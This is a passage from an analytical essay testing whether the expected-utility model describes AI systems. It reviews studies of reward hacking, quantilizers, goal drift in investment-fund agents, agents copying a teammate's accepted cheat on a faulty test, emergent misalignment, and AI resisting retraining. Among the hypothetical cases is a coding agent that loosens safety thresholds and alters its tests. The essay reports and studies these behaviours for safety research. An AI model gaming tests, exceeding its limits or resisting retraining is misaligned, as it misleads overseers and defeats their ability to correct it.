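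Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tried this on simulated robots. An AI model proposed up to 75 movements at a time, a checker predicted each movement's results and scored them for progress and safety, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring movement. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the checker's predictions. In one task, handing over a soda, the robot safely completed five of ten trials when it chose among 5 movements, but only one of ten when it chose among 75.

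They picked that task because it shows the effect clearly. Across all 60 test cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised the rate of safe success from 43.8% to 47.0%, so more search helped somewhat on average, even with a faulty checker. Softer selection often did better still. When the checker overestimated how strongly the robot's arm would respond, always taking the top score gave 47.8%, and the *exp(βu)* rule with a moderate *β* gave 52.2%. With a very low *β*, most of the gain from searching disappeared.

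### Does training produce a maximizer?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue against the common assumption that a model trained to maximize a reward will act to maximize it. They call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it is false for three reasons. The model may be too small to represent the best solution (approximation error). Its training data are a finite and often biased sample of the situations it will meet (estimation error). And training stops before it finds the best settings for the model (optimization error). The model's total shortfall is the sum of these errors. None of them can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice.

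This shows that the assumption is literally false, but not that the errors matter. Maier and colleagues use Goodhart's law to argue that they do. The measure that developers train on differs from what they want, and the effect of further optimization depends on how often that difference is extremely large. If extreme differences are rare compared with extreme values of the true goal, more optimization keeps helping. As they become more common, it stops helping and then does harm, as the cheating programs did. Maier and colleagues think harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because people want many things that the measure leaves out. Since the true goal can't be written down, nobody can calculate in advance where the harm begins. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

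The conclusion is stronger than the mathematics behind it, which covers only particular families of probability distributions. For instance, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which extreme differences lead to over-optimization, but an example doesn't show how common such cases are. Not knowing how often extreme differences occur is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are frequent.

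"Optimization" here also mostly means the training process, which searches for a good model, whereas the expected-utility model describes an AI that searches for a good action. Training might fall well short of its objective and still produce an AI that is very good at pursuing some other goal. So the failure of the Objective Satisfaction Assumption is little evidence about how close an AI comes to maximizing whatever it pursues.

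### Too capable, or not capable enough?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. In their model, the designer has a true reward function and the agent gets an imperfect copy of it. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximizes the copy.

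They argue that a random policy is useless but fairly safe. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over. But if a superintelligent robot maximized the output of an untrained network, it would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. In a more realistic example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing the number of outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could hardly do any of this, since it would struggle to get a single change accepted.

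Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true reward the agent's copy must contain for maximizing that copy to be safe. The minimum is a number that grows as good outcomes become rarer, divided by the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it chose. They argue that this minimum is astronomical for the coding agent, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the agent would need a list of millions or billions of safe outcomes in case some proved unattainable.

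The result depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose performance counts as safe above 0.5, maximizing an arbitrary goal would score at most about 0.001, and the best-placed outcome is attainable one time in a million. The theorem then requires about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. Describing one exact outcome takes terabytes, but pointing to some safe outcome takes much less, unless safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that this makes little difference. They leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

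The theorem is about an agent that maximizes exactly, and the same paper shows that limiting the optimization can reverse the conclusion. If the agent is penalized for departing from the policies that would be best for an agent with no information, it chooses among those policies in proportion to *exp(λ × reward)*, which is the rule above with *λ* in place of *β*. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward can make such an agent better than an uninformed one for some value of *λ*. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but they don't show how a designer could find the right *λ*.

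The prediction of catastrophe is therefore best read as a domain claim about sufficiently capable agents with a fixed objective of this kind. Marklund and colleagues note that most current systems, which developers train and then freeze, don't explicitly optimize such an objective once deployed, though some people worry they may behave as if they did.

### Random errors and systematic ones

When an AI fails, is it pursuing the wrong goal well or the right goal badly? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

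*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". Error-incoherence is different from violating the axioms of expected utility, since a model can answer inconsistently without having any preferences about its answers.

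They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because long attempts at the same question were about as accurate as short ones, but their errors were noticeably more random.

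Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share of errors stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In the larger networks, bias fell faster than variance. These networks seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep heading towards it.

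Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, anyone predicting how an AI will fail cannot neglect the limits on its optimization. But variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the variance itself falls. If a model's bias² and variance are both 50, variance accounts for 50% of its error. If a better model has a bias² of 2 and a variance of 8, variance accounts for 80% of its error, although both quantities are much smaller.

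The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives for them were not seriously wrong. They acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers train them on a badly chosen objective. In their experiments, averaging several answers to a question reduced the random variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. An agent can't average several attempts at an irreversible action, but it can often consider a plan several times before acting.

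### Does a model stop when it has enough?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep going when they should stop. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple numerical tasks lasting 100 steps, with ten trials of each. In one task the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down, much as a body regulates its temperature. Both models mostly succeeded. With two such quantities, both models often did well for a while and then began to push one quantity far above its target.

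In one trial, GPT-4o mini started adding 15 units to a quantity that was already about 300 above its target, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time and was almost 11,000 over. In another task, the models divided ten units between two goods at every step, and each good brought smaller rewards the more of it they had. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put all ten units into one good and finished with 1,076 of that good and 154 of the other. Telling the models to balance the goods helped but didn't entirely prevent this.

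Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the models as resembling runaway optimizers. Yet after every step the models were shown their reward, which fell as a quantity moved away from its target. An agent that maximized this reward would have stayed near the target. The models instead behaved as though they never had enough, which was very far from the best option. As one explanation, Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models were increasingly copying their own recent actions. If so, the behaviour would resemble a stuck habit more than the pursuit of a goal.

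Both models were small and are now old, and the published examples are of runs that went wrong, while other runs succeeded to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same tests, leaves open whether the failures come from limited ability, training or some default tendency. The tests do show that an AI can pursue something without limit because it is a bad optimizer. We therefore can't assume that limits on optimization will keep an AI's behaviour moderate.

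### Giving up the best option on purpose

Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that deliberately don't take the best option. The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, which is a set of possible actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
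2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of the distribution, for example the top 10%.
4. Choose at random from what is left, in proportion to the base probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, the agent approaches a maximizer, though only among actions that the base distribution includes.

A quantilizer is never more than 1/*q* times as likely to take an action as the base distribution is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected cost of relying on the top 10% is therefore at most ten times that of relying on the base distribution. With the 100,000 candidate programs, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% chooses among 1,000, about ten of which are cheats. It has a 1% chance of choosing a cheat, a hundred times the base rate, and the average quality of its choice is about 2.6, whereas a maximizer almost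 always chooses a cheat, worth 0.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. Repeated choices also weaken the protection. If the quantilizer in the example chose 100 programs, each from a new batch, it would have about a 63% chance of choosing at least one cheat.

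Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the measure can understate an action's true value. Carey then tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human play beat the maximizing agents in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping robot game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

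A quantilizer can have coherent preferences, fixed goals and any amount of computing power, and still not do what the expected-utility model predicts. Its failure to take the best option is not negligible, since that is how it is supposed to avoid disasters. Greater intelligence and faster computers would therefore not be enough to make the assumption true of every AI, because whether it is true also depends on what developers decide to build.

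Developers may well decide to build something closer to a maximizer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an agent optimize less strongly would seriously reduce its performance, and doesn't expect the gain in safety to be worth it. That is plausible where the objective is accurate, because any option other than the best one then gives a worse result. Where the objective is flawed, as it was for the robots with the faulty checker, optimizing a little less can improve performance, so developers would have a reason to do it even if they didn't care about safety.

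## Can an AI's goals be treated as fixed?

Whether it is plausible to treat an AI's goals as fixed depends on how long a period the expected-utility model covers. A language model may keep to one goal while it repairs a program, work on hundreds of other things over the next month, and then come out of another round of training with different tendencies. The assumption could cover a single task, a deployment (many tasks with no change to the AI's weights, the numbers it learned in training), or further training as well.

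How long an AI's goal must stay fixed depends on the prediction. A content recommender with a flawed objective can do harm if it keeps that objective only long enough to find and show a harmful item. An AI that gathers money or computing power will mostly use them later, so a forecaster who predicts this behavior usually assumes that the AI's goal will last until then, or at least that the AI expects it to. An AI that resists retraining has to keep its goal from when it learns of the plan to retrain it until it has acted, which might take only a few minutes. But if it behaves well for two years while waiting for a better moment to resist, its goal has to survive any training it gets in the meantime.

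### Guarding a goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, would try to stop its owners from making it want staples instead. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, since a modified version of the AI with a different goal will usually do less to achieve the current one. Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it.

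He allowed for some exceptional systems that would want to change their own utility functions. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might let its customers inspect its goals. If it came to value honesty for its own sake, the customers might trust it enough to pay for a second factory, which would let it make more paperclips.

Omohundro starts with "goal-seeking systems", which already have goals, and expects them to clarify what they want as they improve themselves, until they can express it as a utility function. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on the same subject, gives the example of a chess program that must also play checkers. The program has no definite utility function to protect until it decides how much each game matters.

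Omohundro's argument could therefore explain why an AI's goals stop changing once it is capable enough, but not how it came to have a single lasting goal.

### Where would a fixed goal come from?

In the LessWrong post *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022) asked about this gap. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to nostalgebraist, people who write about AI alignment usually assume that an AGI will have one final goal that nothing inside it can change, and a "wrapper" that decides which of its abilities to use to pursue that goal.

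A fixed overall goal, or "wrapper", doesn't explain an AI's abilities. If an AI with the goal of maximizing paperclips is good at chess, this is because some part of it aims at winning chess games. The paperclip goal doesn't help it choose a move. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, and our goals often change, often in ways we welcome. It is therefore unclear why training should give an AI a fixed goal. nostalgebraist grants that an AI with a wrapper would guard its goal, but points out that this doesn't explain why it would have a wrapper in the first place. That question is separate from whether the AI's preferences are coherent.

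In a reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, Rob Bensinger says that Yudkowsky usually expects goals to start out unstable and become more stable, because a system with stable goals is better at steering the future. Bensinger compares an agent with changing goals to Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf Alice keeps turning it off, both waste their effort. Human Alice will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself, or the two could agree to become a single agent with compromise goals.

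This is a reason to expect goals to settle down eventually, at least in an AI that notices the conflict, loses a lot because of it and can change itself, but it doesn't establish when. People also foresee that their tastes will change, and most do very little about it. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post thinks that the pull towards a fixed goal will be "absolutely tiny, if at all present" compared with the pull towards goals that people specify.

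Quintin Pope doubts that goals come in separate units. Pope thinks a learning system has something more like a spread of values, which depends heavily on the situation and shifts as the system meets new situations. The system's existing values may even give it a reason to adopt a new one. For example, a person who believes in being nice and not stealing may find that neither belief helps them choose a charity. They might adopt utilitarianism for this purpose, but limit it so that it doesn't override their older values in everyday life. Pope also expects such a system to negotiate among its values, and thinks a sufficiently rational one should end up acting as though it had a utility function. If so, an AI might reach the end point Bensinger describes but acquire new values on the way.

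A commenter called TekhneMakre defends the assumption differently, saying that many of the arguments about dangerous AI don't depend on fixed goals, because a mind that keeps changing its aims will still want the things that are useful for most aims. TekhneMakre says that agents with fixed goals are just easier to reason about, and that researchers want to discuss minds that won't rewrite themselves because they have some hope of analysing such minds. Another commenter guesses that researchers may expect decision theory with fixed goals to take 10 to 100 "tao-years" (presumably years of work by the mathematician Terence Tao) to work out, and ten times as long with changing goals.

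Bensinger defends the assumption of fixed goals as a hypothesis about what capable AI will become. TekhneMakre defends it partly by claiming that the conclusions don't depend on it, and partly with what Hindriks would call a tractability claim. If fixed goals turned out to be rare, only Bensinger's defence would fail.

### Dropping a goal on purpose

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an AI to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation relies on means-rationality alone, because its defenders want it to hold whatever the AI's ends are. But according to Southan, Ward and Semler, an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means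 to a goal it has, because the abandoned goal is no longer its own.

A critic of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing the button, loses the goal, and leaves the wall half finished on the second day. She worked towards her goal for as long as she had it, so on Southan, Ward and Semler's account she was never irrational.

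The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it wouldn't be unless she kept her goal. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this objection. They answer that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to protect a means when the means is the goal itself, since any failure will come only after the goal has gone. The critic thinks the irrationality comes earlier, when an agent neglects a necessary means to what she wants at the time, whether or not she will later mind the result.

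Some commenters put the disagreement into symbols. Let *V₀* be the agent's present values, *Vₜ* the values it will have on day *t*, and *sₜ* the state of the world on that day. An agent could try to maximize either of these:

- *Σ V₀(sₜ)*, which judges every day by its present values.
- *Σ Vₜ(sₜ)*, which judges each day by the values it will have on that day.

Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day or 30 cakes a day. Today it values paperclips, and tonight it could switch to valuing cakes. If it keeps its goal for two days, it scores 20 by either formula. If it switches, it makes 10 paperclips and then 30 cakes, which scores 10 by the first formula and 40 by the second. An agent that follows the first formula therefore keeps its goal, while one that follows the second switches and would go on to adopt whatever goal is easiest to satisfy. A commenter points to earlier work by Tom Everitt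 and colleagues, who concluded that an agent resists changes to its goal if it evaluates the future using its current one.

Rhys Southan replied that the timing argument assumes neither formula and doesn't predict that an AI will abandon its goals. Keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is usually rational, but Southan holds that dropping it isn't irrational. Southan also accepts that there may be other reasons to expect an AI to preserve its goals.

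The critic seems to be right about Marian if wanting a blue wall means wanting the future to contain one. The expected-utility model of AI normally includes this assumption, because it scores whole futures by the present utility function. But both of the agents above can satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so coherence doesn't require the assumption. We would need some other reason to think training produces agents of the first sort. One commenter suggests it probably will, because people are roughly like that, nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't, and present AIs also seem to be a bit like that.

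### Drifting from an assigned goal

A change in behaviour is easier to observe than a change in goals. A general who receives new intelligence may abandon one attack and order another while still trying to win the same war. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still have no standard criterion for distinguishing this kind of adaptation from goal drift, where an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given.

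Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having four language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before starting work, gave it the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to switch. The drift score is how far this pressure lowers the share of its budget that the model invests in line with its goal. If the share is 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

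Given only a plain statement of the goal, models told to maximize profits ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimize emissions ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Also telling models that this was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore everything else removed nearly all of the drift.

Stronger instructions were not enough when the model had to switch goals. In another version of the experiment, Arike and colleagues told models to pursue profits for a while as a step towards reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks afterwards, but it sometimes failed to sell those it already had. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of profit-seeking.

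To find out why, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then replaced the model's earlier responses with repeated nonsense. The models that had drifted most before also tended to continue the nonsense, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. This suggests that the models were copying their own past behaviour, which is more like a habit than a new goal. But in the hardest version, GPT-4o mini also named a goal that matched the competing one in a large majority of runs. Either its goal had changed or it was inferring a goal from its own recent actions, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

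Newer models do better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and made it worse, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. Several others seemed to identify the correct goal but pursued it badly. Models did something similar in a related test, where they put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones.

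Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt halfway through a run, from maximizing profits to minimizing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. They may have failed to detect the new prompt or followed the pattern of their earlier actions, so this result isn't clear evidence of the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually switched.

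Something a model learned in training may also override its assigned goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. The rule might be to skip a security check to save time, for example, while the code contained comments supporting the opposite choice. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it every time. It showed little such drift when the rule required the check and the comments favoured speed.

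The learned preference for security may have stayed constant while repeated comments gave it more and more influence. If so, the agent's goals were fixed, but they always included more than the assigned rule. The pattern is not universal, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when given comments that anonymous data was less useful. Still, Saebo and colleagues show that a forecaster can go wrong by treating an agent's instructions as its utility function.

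### A teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how much an agent's surroundings can matter. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code designed to pass that test, which its instructions forbade. When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

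Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated. The rate was 4% among agents with the same weights whose record contained only honest work.

The record may have changed only the agents' beliefs, not their goals. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if the system accepts its work, loses 0.5 for breaking a rule, and expects honest work to fail and earn nothing. If it thinks a cheat has a 30% chance of acceptance, cheating is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it stays honest. If the record raises its estimate to 95%, cheating is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so it cheats, even though its utility function is the same.

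Some of the results fit this explanation. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. But 68% is still high for a cheat that was no longer marked as accepted. The agents may also have learned how to cheat. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number who cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

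The change persisted within a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the change was lost with the conversation. The effect also varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

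A company that tested gpt-5.6-luna agents one at a time would have expected about 7% of them to cheat. That estimate could have been badly wrong for a team of agents, even if their goals never changed. The company would have assumed that the agents' goal was to follow their instructions, when getting their work accepted may have been at least as strong a goal.

### When training changes more than it should

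Further training is supposed to change a model, but it can change far more than developers intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment, which they found after training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes and not mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were hostile or otherwise misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

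A change of means can't easily explain this, since praising the enslavement of humans doesn't help anyone write insecure code. The code itself wasn't the whole cause either, because the effect almost vanished when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant to be. But about four in five of its answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, so training hadn't simply replaced one utility function with another. This is closer to Pope's picture, in which a system has a mixture of values and training shifts the balance between them. Vaid also cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat during training later cheated on unrelated tasks.

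### How long is long enough?

Within a task, "the goal is fixed" can be a reasonable negligibility assumption. It is most defensible when a recent model has clear instructions and hasn't been shown anyone else's work, and the aim is to predict the general direction of its behavior. The evidence doesn't support much more than that. Menon and colleagues ran each version of the investment test ten times, and a model that drifts in up to a quarter of runs could still show no drift in ten. The assumption is much weaker when the model takes over from another agent or works on a team.

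During a deployment, an AI's assigned goal changes whenever a user asks for something new. Only a more general tendency could stay fixed, such as doing what the current user wants or getting work accepted. Such a tendency may well persist while the weights are unchanged, but a forecaster has to know what it is and how it responds to different surroundings. Someone who knows only how a model behaves alone should limit the forecast to similar conditions, where each task starts fresh and there is no shared record. This limit is a domain assumption, and a developer can make it true by keeping agents apart. The forecast would then not cover long projects or large teams of agents.

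A modeller can't treat changes in an AI's goals as negligible during further training, because that training is meant to change the AI's behaviour. The modeller can still limit the claim that goals are fixed to the time after training ends, or to AIs that are able and inclined to keep their goals while developers train them. Arike and colleagues note that language models have sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to, so such AIs may not be purely hypothetical.

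To resist retraining, an AI needs to keep its goal only until it has acted, and to judge the future by that goal. Evidence that goals shift over months of training is therefore a weak objection to the prediction that an AI will resist a change it learns about today. It is a much stronger objection to the prediction that an AI will hide one goal through several rounds of training and act on it years later, unless the AI can stop the training from changing that goal.

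## Which AI systems is the model meant to cover?

A forecaster who limits a prediction to agents that work alone, with no shared record, is making a domain assumption. People can also make one about the whole expected-utility model, by saying that it applies only to some AI systems. Several authors did this years before the preference tests of 2025 and 2026, but they differed on which systems the model covers.

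### Where authors draw the line

Yudkowsky's claim, in his article for Arbital, is about "sufficiently optimized" agents. He means agents that have been through optimization "strong enough and general enough" to remove any behaviour that does plainly worse than some alternative that is cheap to compute. He allows several exceptions:

- There are so many possible designs for a mind that some highly optimized ones probably depart from the theory in a systematic way.
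- Something better than probability theory and decision theory may exist, and an advanced AI might follow that instead.
- A method of training might produce a very capable AI and still reliably overlook one form of incoherence. The AI would also have to tolerate this incoherence in itself, or it would remove it later.
- Developers might get a powerful AI by running known algorithms on a huge amount of computing power, and then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents.

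In *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky separates the claim that the first AGI "will behave as if it is maximizing some utility function" from the claim that AI will behave "more and more" like this as it improves well beyond the human level. Grue_Slinky thinks a person could reasonably accept only the second claim, because the pressures towards coherence seem to grow with capability. Humans pursue goals fairly well but only partly satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the first AGI may be much the same. Depending on how quickly AI improves after that, researchers might have many years to work on systems that are less dangerous than true maximizers.

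Joe Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They must also "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world, and understand reasonably well what having power over people would do for them. Carlsmith doesn't mention coherent preferences in these conditions. He argues separately that such systems will be much harder to build without unintended power-seeking than with it, so a critic could reject that claim while agreeing about which systems he has in mind.

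The expected-utility model and Carlsmith's argument cover different sets of AI systems. An AI with a gap in its preferences about when to shut down could meet all of Carlsmith's conditions, although the expected-utility model doesn't fit it. A chess program can have coherent preferences, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover it because the program has no representation of power.

### What a narrow domain costs

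Musgrave, as quoted by Caamaño Alegre, says a theory becomes "less testable and hence less significant" as its domain assumptions become more unrealistic. In the extreme case, where no government balances its budget, economists can't test a theory of balanced budgets.

An expected-utility model that covers only superintelligence has nothing to apply to yet, like a theory of balanced budgets in a world where no budget is balanced. Experiments on present language models can neither refute nor confirm it, whether they find many circular preferences or hardly any. So a defender can't dismiss the ladder tests, which language models often failed, on the ground that present AI is outside the domain, and then cite the low rate of preference cycles in the largest language models as support.

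"Significant" here means explaining a great deal, as it did for Friedman. A theory about one future machine would explain very little, yet it could matter enormously if somebody built the machine. So a narrow domain is not a reason to ignore the model. But at least until there is a superintelligence to observe, the case for the model has to rest on arguments such as the one from exploitation.

Adding assumptions can narrow the domain quickly. Caamaño Alegre reports the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's complaint that some economic models contain so many assumptions, around sixteen in one case, that their results may not carry over to anything outside the model. The AI model's three main assumptions are coherent preferences, nearly unbounded optimization and fixed goals. If each held for half of all advanced AIs, independently of the others, all three would hold for only an eighth. If they weren't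 independent, the share could be anything from zero to half.

The choice of theorem can also affect which AI systems the model covers. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries with known odds, and that "a theorem only relevant to casinos isn't all that interesting". The commenter prefers theorems in which the agent has to form its own probabilities. Another commenter replies that a few known odds are enough, because they can be used to measure the agent's other probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and is indifferent between a 60% chance of A (with B otherwise) and a deal that gives it A if it rains and B if it doesn't. It is then treating rain as 60% likely. The first commenter accepts this for agents with separate parts for estimating probabilities and making decisions, but doubts that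 every agent is built that way.

### Retreat or refinement?

Mäki notes that modellers may restrict a model's domain because they have discovered that a neglected factor matters. The restriction can still look like a clarification. Caamaño Alegre points out that a domain assumption singles out a factor because it is not negligible.

Suppose someone uses the expected-utility model to predict which supplier an AI purchasing agent will choose, and says the agent's inconsistencies are too small to matter. An experimenter then shows that in 14% of close decisions the agent picks whichever supplier is listed first. If the model's defender replies that it is about more advanced systems, they have conceded that the inconsistencies matter, given up the prediction about the purchasing agent, and made a new claim about machines that nobody has built. People who don't notice the change may keep trusting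 the model to describe present AI.

Something similar came up in the comments on *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a post by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod. DragonGod wanted advocates of the maximizer model to explain why the most sophisticated present systems aren't maximizers. One commenter agreed that some AIs, including Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, are not, but expected somebody to build a maximizer. Waiting to see one first, the commenter said, would be like waiting for a rocket to reach space before working out how to aim it. As far as the exchange shows, the commenter had never claimed that present AIs were coherent, so this was not a retreat. Still, no observation of a present AI would count against the reply.

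Scientists often have good reasons to adjust a theory after a failed test. The philosopher Karl Popper objected to adjustments that do nothing except save the theory. Caamaño Alegre's example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed metals gave off when heated in air. But the metals gained weight, so some chemists proposed, without other evidence, that phlogiston had negative weight.

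Her other example is harder to judge. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus held, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but for a long time nobody could detect this. Copernicans could reply that the stars were too far away for the shift to be seen. This must have sounded like an excuse, but it implied that good enough instruments would reveal the shift, and astronomers detected it in the 1830s.

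The claim that the expected-utility model is about more advanced AI is a legitimate refinement if its defender has a reason, besides the failed test, for drawing the boundary between systems the model covers and systems it doesn't, says where that boundary is before the next test, and accepts that the claim has consequences we can check. If the boundary moves whenever an experimenter finds another inconsistency, the claim only protects the theory.

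Grue_Slinky's view that coherence pressures grow with capability gives a reason for the boundary and suggests that lapses should become rarer as AI systems approach it. The preference tests gave mixed evidence of this. Even steady improvement could take a long time to make lapses rare enough. If a model lapses on 8% of some kind of choice, and each new generation halves the rate, it takes 13 generations to reach one lapse in 100,000, the rate that would make the purchasing agent reasonably safe with a company's only records.

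It also helps if the defender can offer another model for the systems left out. Mäki quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that economics combines thinking in terms of models with "the art of choosing models" relevant to the world at the time. An economist who says that a model that leaves out fairness doesn't apply to the labour market can use a different model there. Someone who excludes present language models from the expected-utility model should be able to say how to predict their behaviour instead.

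### Recognizing the right systems in advance

Yudkowsky claimed in 2015 that sufficiently optimized agents look coherent. Because he included that condition from the start, he doesn't need to narrow his claim when experimenters find incoherent language models. But it is hard to tell which systems meet the condition. If an AI pays $150 to ride around in a circle, he could say that it wasn't sufficiently optimized. If the circular trip is our only evidence of that, however, his claim is true by definition. We need a way to identify the systems in the claim's domain without first checking whether they behave like maximizers.

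A commenter on Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* asks what would count as strong and general optimization, and considers several answers without settling on one. Current language models are hard to classify. They seem to fit Yudkowsky's exception, because developers make them by applying a great deal of computing power to known algorithms, and the models can't normally change their own weights while they work. But their training is a search for whatever does best across an enormous range of material, which looks a lot like strong and general optimization.

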